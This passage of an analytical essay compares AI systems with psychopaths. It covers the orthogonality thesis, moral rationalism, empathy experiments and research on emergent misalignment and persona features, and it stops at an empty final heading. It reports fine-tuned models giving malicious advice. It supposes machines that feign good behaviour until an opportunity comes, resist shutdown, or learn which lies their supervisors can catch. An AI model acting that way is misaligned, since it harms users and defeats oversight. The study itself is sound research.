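Byrnes does not expect today's language models to be ruthless by default, because he thinks nearly all their abilities come from imitation. His prediction about superintelligence also depends on his claim that imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that they would have to keep the ideas that helped them achieve their goals, and that over the centuries this process would dilute what they had learned from people.

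One reader reasonably objects in a comment on the post that humans also kept the ideas that worked, yet did not all become ruthless, because they had social instincts throughout. If language models acquire something similar by imitating people, they might keep it while they learn from results. The commenter also points out that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, so models learn from rewards as well as from human examples. Many systems therefore fall between Byrnes's two kinds of machine.

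Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate a man before and after a month of studying a new subject, but cannot imitate how he learned it. Even if he is right, this gives us reason to doubt that language models could invent a civilisation, but not to think that models able to do so would lose their restraint. His prediction is more convincing for a machine that starts from nothing and learns only to maximise a reward than for one that begins with human behaviour. The commenter still expects developers to make such systems ruthless by accident unless they are skilful or extremely lucky.

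The prediction also depends on ruthlessness being advantageous. In a forum discussion, Byrnes disputes the view that chances to profit from antisocial behaviour are extremely rare. He says that people who have never spent months looking for such chances cannot judge how rare they are. He points to the success of Stalin and Hitler, and attributes the imprisonment of many sociopaths to a lack of skill. The dictators are weak evidence, because he picked them from among those who succeeded, and nobody knows how many equally ruthless men failed early. His point about searching is stronger, because most people dismiss a fraud before working out whether it would succeed, while a machine without scruples could examine thousands and try only the best one.

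### Recognising distress without being moved by it

A group led by Leonardo Christov-Moore, which includes Damasio and Kingson Man, makes a related prediction in a 2023 article in *Science Robotics*. They argue that current work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on recognising people's feelings and performing sympathy, and leaves out affect. They want machines that are vulnerable, as Damasio proposed, and that have affective as well as cognitive empathy.

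Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested part of this idea with simple learning programs. They took their first game from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, controls all the food, and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step and then stays hungry until it gets food. The game ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The possessor earns reward by reducing a quantity called its drive:

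drive = own hunger + w × partner's hunger

When w was zero, the possessor rarely passed any food, and letting it observe whether its partner was hungry made little difference. When w was 0.5, so that the partner's hunger counted half as much as its own, the possessor learned to keep both of them fed. It passed food very often, just in case, unless it could observe the partner's hunger, which let it concentrate on the times when the partner needed food. Only an agent with some affective empathy gave much help, and cognitive empathy made that help more precise.

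In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares and infer its partner's hunger from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers. It first learned what its own expressions meant, then used this to read its partner's. The pair survived for about 340 steps on average when the possessor could only infer its partner's hunger, and for about 2,800 when that hunger also counted in the possessor's own drive. The inference worked because the researchers had given both agents the same way of expressing hunger, so a machine with a body unlike ours could not learn to read human faces by studying itself.

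These results fit the group's argument, but the simplest game almost guarantees them. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the better choice for a possessor concerned only with its own hunger, so such an agent has no use for information about its partner. In a more revealing third version, both agents could move around, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A far-sighted selfish agent would have had some reason to keep its partner alive, yet agents with w at zero still did not learn to help. They might have needed more experience, since each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

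"Sociopathic" is also a strong word for what these agents did. They neglected their partners, but the games gave them no way to deceive or threaten anyone. To learn whether cognitive empathy without concern leads to manipulation, researchers would need a game in which the possessor could gain by misleading its partner.

### Whether the cause is the same

A machine could behave exactly like a psychopath for different reasons. Byrnes thinks that social rewards are weak in sociopaths. *The Intense World Theory of Autism* ends with a speculative "dim world theory of psychopathy", the opposite of the idea that autistic people experience the world too intensely. If something like this is right, a psychopath has ordinary social drives that are very weak. A machine rewarded only for profit has no social drives to strengthen.

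Engineers who overlooked this difference could test for the wrong thing. Nerantzi mentions a proposal to study psychopathy in order to avoid reproducing it in AI. The proposal concentrates on two weaknesses found in experiments: psychopaths take other people's perspectives less automatically, and they learn less well from punishment. A machine could show neither weakness and still have no concern for anyone. It might always keep track of everyone's beliefs because that was useful, and it might change its behaviour after a single penalty. Its quick learning would even help it discover which kinds of dishonesty its supervisors could detect.

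The proposal makes more sense as a way to prevent particular faults. For example, a machine that ignored penalties while pursuing a reward would be dangerous whatever its values. Fixing that fault would make the machine more prudent but wouldn't make it kinder.

### Where the comparison is too alarming

A person with psychopathy has appetites, and Hare's checklist of psychopathic traits includes a need for stimulation, an inflated sense of self-worth, living off other people and sexual promiscuity. He may steal because he wants money, start a fight because he is angry, or ruin a colleague because he is bored and wants to feel important. A machine need not have any of these motives. Without them, it would not hold a grudge against an engineer who corrected it or hurt someone out of boredom.

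Callousness explains only part of the harm that people associate with psychopaths. Byrnes notes that some people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder mainly have trouble with anger. A machine without anger or concern for others would therefore lack both a common cause of violence and a common restraint on it.

A machine's goals may also be very narrow. Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess and design computer chips. A chess program will sacrifice its queen to win, but insulting its opponent or stealing from him would not help it win. A callous man who plays chess has debts, rivals and ambitions outside the game, and calling the program a psychopath encourages people to imagine that it has them too.

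Psychopaths are also usually selfish, whereas a machine may have no goal except one that somebody else gave it. Such a machine could still do harm. For example, if someone told it to raise money for a children's hospital, it could defraud thousands of donors to do so.

### Where the comparison is too mild

Many psychopaths plan badly, but a capable machine might not. It could behave well for years if it expected a better opportunity to do harm later, so its record of good behaviour would be much less informative than a person's.

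Crable points out that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, while neither pain nor a fear of death restrains an AI system. This difference is smaller than it seems, because a machine with a long-term goal may still have a reason to avoid being switched off. But a person who fears prison may avoid crime in general, even when he could probably escape punishment, while a machine might weigh the risk against the gain each time.

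A psychopath also lives among people about as strong and clever as he is. They warn one another about him, refuse to lend him money, fire him or call the police. He has to sleep, and he can be in only one place at a time. A machine such as a ruthless emulation might think much faster than people or run as thousands of cooperating copies, and would then face far less resistance.

The lack of human appetites can also make a machine more dangerous, because appetites compete with one another. A swindler may abandon a fraud because he has fallen in love, wants a holiday or already has enough money. A machine could pursue one goal more steadily than any person, and if it were told to make as much money as possible, no amount would be enough. The swindler also has some stake in the human world. He needs food and air, he may want admirers, and if he enjoys manipulating people, he has a reason to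 want them to exist. A machine might have no reason to want people to exist once it could do without their help.

The comparison can exaggerate or understate the danger, depending mainly on how broad the machine's goal is and how much power it has. Calling a program that only designs chips a "psychopath" exaggerates the danger, because the word suggests malice and ambition that the program lacks. If a powerful machine has an open-ended goal, the word understates the danger because it suggests an opponent with human limits.

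### Homo economicus as a rival model

Nerantzi reports that writers have compared Homo economicus, the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economic theory, both to AI agents and to subclinical psychopaths. These writers describe him as emotionally shallow, opportunistic and willing to manipulate others, but say he has no temper and never gets bored.

He is often the better guide to what a competent, indifferent machine would do, because we can calculate how he would respond to incentives. In the earlier case of the colleague, an agent without concern gained 4 points by deceiving him instead of helping, and lost 20 if anyone caught it. If p is the chance that someone catches it and the fine is f points instead of 20, the agent helps only when:

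p × f > 4

When p, the chance of being caught, is 0.2, any fine above 20 is enough to deter the agent. If the agent thinks of a lie that cuts p to 0.01, the fine has to be above 400. A psychopath absorbed in the prize might ignore either fine, but homo economicus would be deterred whenever p times the fine exceeded the value of the prize, and only then.

Nerantzi suggests that lawyers could look to the economics of crime for ways to deter agents that cannot suffer. The sum shows that this would work only if supervisors catch enough of the lies and the agent has something to lose. If the agent has only 300 points, no fine can stop it from telling the better lie. Supervisors would have to become more likely to detect that lie, or give the agent some reason to care about the colleague.

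Homo economicus is a poor model of a machine in other ways. He is selfish by definition, so he doesn't represent the fundraising machine that keeps nothing for itself. He is also perfectly consistent, so he may be a poor guide to systems that learned mainly by imitating people, who are rarely that consistent.

The comparison with homo economicus also gives less warning about misleading appearances than the comparison with psychopaths does. Anyone who does business with homo economicus expects him to look after his own interests and reads the contract carefully, but a charming psychopath can persuade people that no contract is necessary. Customers who receive warm, attentive replies from a chatbot may make the same mistake. Knowing that psychopaths can learn the language of concern gives these customers a reason to check what the chatbot does for them.

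## Whether intelligence brings moral motives with it

Some people expect greater intelligence to solve the problem of the indifferent machine. They argue that a machine far more intelligent than we are would understand better than we do why fraud and cruelty are wrong, so it would avoid them. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), a paper on how people judge AI, treats the assumption that smarter AI is more moral as an apparent misconception. But a long tradition in philosophy holds that anyone who reasons well enough will want to act rightly, and it isn't obvious why machines should be an exception.

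### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gives the best-known statement of the opposite view in *The Superintelligent Will*. He holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. One of his examples is a highly intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

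Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. Better reasoning helps an agent predict what will happen but does not determine which outcomes it values, as in the borrower's choice between repaying and leaving town.

In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Apart from such goals, he argues, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

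His argument is simplest for emulations. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an emulation could have any goal that a person has ever had. For superintelligent machines, he imagines an "Oracle" that accurately answers questions about the world, much like the tools that Hawkins's supporters propose. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent machine with a cruel goal. That machine would query the Oracle about the outcome of each of its options and choose the cruellest, so the two together would form a superintelligent agent with a cruel goal. A critic has to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that it would refuse to answer. An Oracle that cared how people used its answers might well refuse, but Hawkins's supporters want a tool without such concerns.

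### Possible pairings and likely ones

Under the thesis, almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible, but some pairings may be more likely than others. Suppose 10% of simple machines and 90% of highly intelligent ones cared about people. Intelligence would then be good evidence that a machine cared about people, but the thesis would still be true because some highly intelligent machines would not.

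*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who write about AI risk of defending the claim about possibility and then relying on the claim about likelihood. Bostrom, however, notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily engineers could give a machine a particular goal. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about engineering that needs its own evidence.

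Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in a similarly modest way, arguing that if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody about to release a very capable agent should be extremely confident that it won't seek power.

The thesis is compatible with a faithful emulation keeping its original's motives, which Bostrom thinks possible. It gives no reason to expect the borrower's emulation to stop caring about her friend. It only rules out assuming that a machine without motives copied from a person would start caring because it was intelligent.

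### Hume, the rationalists and the amoralist

Bostrom's thesis resembles an older claim by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that a belief can move someone to act only when combined with a desire. If the borrower learns that her friend needs the money for his rent, then on Hume's view this belief leads her to pay only because she wants him to be all right, or wants something else that paying would bring. The debtor can believe the same thing and still buy his train ticket. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about right and wrong without gaining a motive.

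Bostrom says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. A strong enough desire could outweigh those beliefs, or a very intelligent machine might never form them. A machine might also be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, though this matters little for machines modelled on the brain.

Rationalists, in a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant, hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason. On their view, the debtor has a reason to repay the debt, whatever he wants, and that reason would motivate him if he fully understood it and was thinking rationally. Many rationalists accept motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Externalists think that moral judgements usually motivate people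 but need not.

Philosophers test internalism by imagining an amoralist, a person who knows what is right and does not care. Suppose the debtor sincerely believes that people ought to repay their friends, but leaves town without paying and feels no regret. If such a man is possible, internalism is false. Internalists reply that he doesn't really judge that he ought to repay, and knows only what other people call right. Real psychopaths are hard to use as evidence here because, as The Brains Blog warns, a manipulative person's moral statements may be only a verbal performance.

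Internalism would be a weak safeguard even if it were true. The motivation it guarantees can be too small to change what an agent does. In the example of the employee, an agent that gave her colleague's welfare a weight of 0.2 still deceived him. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many internalists accept only a conditional version, in which moral judgements motivate people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man may sincerely judge that he ought to visit his sick brother and feel no inclination to go. A machine might also fail to meet the condition.

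### Psychopaths as evidence against rationalism

In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that psychopaths are a problem for moral rationalism. He told students about a killer who said he knew that hurting people was wrong but didn't care, and most of them thought the killer did understand that it was wrong. This suggests that internalism is not part of the ordinary idea of moral judgement. Nichols also drew on the experiments in which psychopathic offenders barely distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. Because the offenders' reasoning seemed normal but their emotions did not, he concluded that the capacity for moral judgement depends on emotion.

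These two arguments depend on different kinds of psychopath. To refute internalism, philosophers need someone who makes sound moral judgements but has no motivation to act on them. To show that moral judgement comes from emotion, they need someone who reasons well but whose moral judgement is faulty. Nichols can use both arguments because the killer in his questionnaire is imaginary, but nobody can cite the same real offenders for both conclusions. The evidence of faulty judgement is also weak, as the pooled studies showed.

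Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, disputes the assumption that psychopaths reason normally. She argues that their practical reason, the kind that guides action, is impaired, so rationalists can explain their immorality just as well as people who attribute it to missing emotions. The prisoners who kept playing a losing card game seem to support her. But her argument also requires poor reasoning to cause callousness, and the two may only occur together in the people researchers select. If poor reasoning does cause callousness, making these prisoners stop and think should make them kinder as well as more prudent. The five-second pause in the card game improved their play, but the experiment did not test their kindness.

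*Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* (Kennett, 2006) also defends rationalism and finds it fully compatible with the evidence cited against it. Rationalists still have to explain what is irrational about a callous person who plans well. *On Rational Amoralists* (Zavaliy, 2012) argues that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, a callous person who runs his life well is not irrational. If it means unmoved by moral reasons, rationalists have won the argument by definition. The philosopher Zarpentine suggests that we may have to reject moral rationalism to preserve morality. If morality had to be something reason requires of everyone, and reason did not require it, nothing would be morally wrong.

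Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, offers rationalists a different defence. Drawing on Damasio's work, he argues that responding to reasons involves emotions. A person with shallow emotions might then fail to respond to moral reasons that apply to him as much as to anyone else. This may well save rationalism, but if responding to moral reasons requires emotion, a machine that planned brilliantly without emotion might not respond to them, so intelligence alone may not be enough to make machines moral.

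Maibom has since warned against drawing quick conclusions from psychopathy about empathy, decision-making and moral judgement. Her caution seems right, because both sides need cases in which only emotion or only reason is impaired, and the offenders in these studies are rarely impaired in just one of the two.

### Autism and acquired sociopathy

Kennett had made a more positive case for rationalism in 2002. She pointed to autistic people who find it hard to tell what others are feeling but take morality very seriously. They may work out what they owe others by explicit reasoning. Many psychopaths are good at telling what others are feeling but don't care about them. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, not on empathy.

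Kennett's argument works only if these people lack affective empathy as well as cognitive empathy. The British study of autistic and psychopathic traits linked autistic traits only to weaker cognitive empathy, so they may still have affective empathy. An autistic woman may need help noticing that she has hurt a friend, but be upset without any prompting once she knows. Such people are good evidence that moral seriousness doesn't require skill at reading others, but weaker evidence that reason can supply the concern. Kennett could answer that some autistic people insist on fairness even when nobody's feelings are at stake, though a love of fairness may be an emotional attachment too.

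In 2003 the philosopher Adina Roskies used cases of acquired sociopathy to argue against internalism. People like Elliot still answer moral questions much as others do, but they often fail to act on their answers, and they show little of the usual skin response to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies concluded that they make genuine moral judgements without being motivated by them. They are better candidates for the amoralist than psychopaths are, because they learned what "wrong" means while their emotions were normal. Elliot's brain injury came in middle age and is unlikely to have made him forget the meaning of the word.

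Roskies's argument needs a patient who sincerely makes a moral judgement and, at the same moment, has no motivation to act on it. Critics, including Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine, question whether the evidence shows this. A patient who says what a man in a story ought to do may not be thinking "I ought not to do this" when he makes a bad decision of his own, and a weak skin response doesn't prove that he has no motive at all. These patients also fail to act on their judgements about money and work, so defenders of conditional internalism can say that the patients are not practically rational. Roskies's cases therefore count mainly against the strongest form of internalism, which allows no exceptions.

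### Whether fears about AI depend on two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. They argue that a machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence, which includes human intelligence and more, and humans can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

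Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a general, who may decide that the battle is no longer worth winning. They imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They see no good reason why a program that could think this broadly would be unable to think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

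In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it. A superintelligent program that cares only about Go could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. It could also consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them. The claim may be false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", but if it means "causes less suffering", the program can agree that the claim is true and still care only about Go.

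This is a good answer to the charge of ambiguity, because it shows how a machine could think about anything while pursuing a narrow goal. It doesn't show that a machine able to reflect on its goals would keep them, so Häggström offers a separate argument for that. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and that considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for judging the change is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would produce a million paperclips and changing it would produce a thousand, it will keep its goal. It would change its goal only in special circumstances, for example if a more powerful AI offered it a mountain of paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy it if it refused.

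Häggström's argument fits a machine with one explicit goal better than it fits a copy of a human brain. People sometimes change what they care about after thinking it over. Bostrom suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are, and an emulation would presumably be just as unsure. The debtor's emulation might reflect on how it had treated its friend and decide to pay.

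Dung replies that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drive for food, which people do not revise. A hunger striker refuses to eat for a cause but still feels hungry. If reflection changes only learned values, a brain-like learner built without any drive to care about people might reflect for years without acquiring one. But people who object to their own cruelty seem to revise something deeper than a plan for getting food. Dung also allows that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI but not in humans.

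### Whether a machine could discover morality

Häggström admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips. This assumption could be false if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

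Dung reports that, in a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to be externalists.

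Bostrom also argues that the combination would not protect anyone. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a genuine moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation. It implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Someone might object that a superintelligent machine ought to be capable of genuine moral judgement, but he answers that it could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability full moral understanding requires.

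*Against Coercion* (2026) points out that a machine that discovered objective morality would follow it whether or not its designers liked the result. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about the possibility that pleasure is all that matters. A machine that acted on this might rearrange as much matter as it could into whatever form produces the most pleasure, which is very unlikely to be human brains.

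### Whether learning requires values

In 2020 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. This objection does not require a machine to be moved by abstract truths. Dung replies that sensitivity is an ability, not a motive, and a swindler needs to notice who is trusting and who is afraid. Railton bases his suggestion partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but these are too inconsistent to give it much support.

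Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot work without values at all. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns:

possible sequences of moves = 30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

Chess has more possible games than the universe has particles, and real life offers far more options than chess. No agent can examine them all, so it needs something to direct its attention to what matters. According to Heylighen, values do this for animals. He thinks that language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. For example, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material.

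Heylighen is probably right that a capable agent needs a learned sense of what is relevant, which is close to Damasio's account of somatic markers. But this sense need not be moral. It isn't in chess programs, and a swindler can use his to quickly find lonely people with savings.

Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, but it concerns how one kind of machine acquires its values, not which machines are possible. Human writing also describes fraud and murder in detail, so a model trained on it learns about bad conduct as well as good. Dung notes that developers train commercial language models further with rewards, which may favour different behaviour than the original text does.

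Engineers can train a program to excel at almost any video-game score they choose, even a badly chosen one. Nobody knows whether a machine could learn to handle the whole range of real-world tasks from almost any reward, and Dung himself leaves the question open. If a machine could not, this would limit which goals a highly intelligent machine could have. For example, Byrnes suspects that a learner may need curiosity and an early interest in people. Intelligence would bring moral motives with it only if the necessary rewards also included some concern for people's welfare.

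## What artificial agents show about changing values while keeping abilities

Brain damage and psychopathy change several things at once, and researchers cannot choose which. But they can change what an artificial agent pursues and then measure what it can still do. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, which differ from copied brains in ways that limit what the results can show.

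### One algorithm, many rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A typical method learns a value function, the forecast of reward that Sutskever compared to emotion, and corrects it after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The part in brackets is a prediction error, like the one that dopamine neurons signal. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1, the old estimate is 5, the reward is 2 and the estimate for the next situation is 6. The error is 3, so the new estimate is 5.3. The result would be the same whether the program got the reward for rescuing a character in a game or for robbing him.

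Google DeepMind trained one design of this kind to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen and the score. Its later program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with only the game and its rewards changing each time.

But the engineers trained a new network for each game, so these programs never switched goals. Part of a trained program's skill is tied to its goal. If someone moved a trained chess program to the variant in which each player tries to lose all his pieces, its information about how the pieces move would still be correct, but its estimates of which positions are promising would be unreliable until it had learned new ones.

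Games also have fixed rules and clear scores, and a program can play millions of them. A machine that could learn about the whole world but was rewarded only for counting sand might never learn chemistry, because chemistry would not improve its score until the machine already knew a great deal.

### Copying text instead of a brain

Unlike an emulation or a brain-like learner, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of mostly human writing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why this could teach it about emotion. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that represents their emotions will predict the text better.

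The developers then train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare the model to an author writing a character in a novel.

Human writing contains both concern and cruelty, so a language model trained on it learns to predict what a guilty borrower would say to her friend as well as what a debtor who leaves town would say to avoid suspicion. Both predictions use the same information about loans and friendship, so it may be easy to change which character a model plays without changing what it has learned.

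A language model that switches from a kind character to a cruel one shows how flexible a system trained on many people's writing can be. The switch is weaker evidence about what would happen if engineers altered the drives of a single copied brain.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's model GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

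Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that code was not essential. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice told someone who needed money to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or print counterfeit notes. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones.

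One possible explanation is that the wrong answers carried hidden traces of the model that wrote them, which was told to be wrong. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning. It wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers. It became misaligned too, and some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona. A score contains far less information than thousands of written answers, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something already present in the model.

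Later work has found the effect in many models, but unevenly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 model families, insecure code has this effect only on the versions specialised for programming. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts how badly it will answer each question afterwards. This also suggests the training builds on tendencies the model already had.

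### Whether the models kept their abilities

When a model gives harmful answers after training, the training may have changed its aims or damaged it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight freely downloadable models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then used 3,202 test items to check for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items from the field each dataset covered, so that a model trained on insecure code could not count as misaligned for writing more of it.

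If r is the share of bad answers before the training and r′ the share afterwards, then:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% bad answers to 60% would have a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The researchers measured ability separately, with science questions, school mathematics and instruction-following tests. They also recorded how often answers were coherent, meaning that the model had understood the question and replied meaningfully. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

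| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

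Four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, behaved much worse while their ability scores hardly changed. This is the best evidence here that a model's conduct can change while much of its ability remains. When the researchers trained models on the same questions with good answers, the models hardly became misaligned, so the content of the answers caused the change.

But the same four models also gave coherent answers much less often. Qwen3-8B did mathematics as well as before, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. An agent that often answers incoherently has lost a useful ability, even if it still does well on tests. The researchers counted bad behaviour only among coherent answers, and those answers may be unrepresentative. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest shift, also lost ability, so part of its apparent change of character may be damage.

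The two newest models in the study shifted least, but this doesn't show that newer models are immune to the effect. Most of Gemma-4-31B's shift came from deception, where it scored 0.425. If a model already gave deceptive answers to 60% of these questions, a shift of that size would raise that to about 77%. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, perhaps because of its training. The researchers adjusted only small additions to each network, and in this model those additions reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different results.

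Models with the same overall score could also behave quite differently. Earlier studies mostly relied on a few open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on eight such questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. On average, the models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but they had become more discriminatory. A model can therefore have some misaligned values without having others.

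Reversing the change may also be harder than it appeared. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers. Short answers leave less room for harmful content, so a model that has learned to reply briefly may seem to have recovered even if its values have not improved.

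### Personas inside the model

To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training and tested what each one did. Ten strongly influenced misalignment. The researchers called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Increasing this feature's activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

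In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62%. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most had almost no such effect, so the effect depends on which feature is strengthened.

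The researchers then searched a million web documents for passages that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and the pursuit of power. This fits the idea that language models absorb human cruelty along with everything else, though the researchers had to search a substitute collection because the developers had not published their training data. Training the models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on the same content rewritten by a language model as questions and answers did. A model may learn what villains are like by reading about them, but it may take practice in answering as a villain to make the model act like one.

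In 2025 a group including researchers at Anthropic published a simpler way to find such traits, which they called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The researchers collect the model's internal activity when it shows the trait and when it does not, and subtract the averages:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

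They can then add a multiple of this vector to the model's activity while it writes:

new activity = old activity + strength × persona vector

A positive strength increases the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Engineers can also use the vector to monitor a model, because activity along it shows when the trait is becoming stronger. Other researchers have built ten vectors, one for each end of five standard dimensions of human personality, and combined them by addition. If traits combine this easily, a developer could in principle make a model less callous without retraining it.

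These methods provide limited evidence about ability. Wang, Vetter and their colleagues increased the strength of a feature only while no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Coherence is also a modest test of ability, since a model can write a clear plan for a bank robbery that would fail. To show that a change of persona leaves ability intact, researchers would have to test how well the altered model carries out difficult tasks, including harmful ones.

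### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

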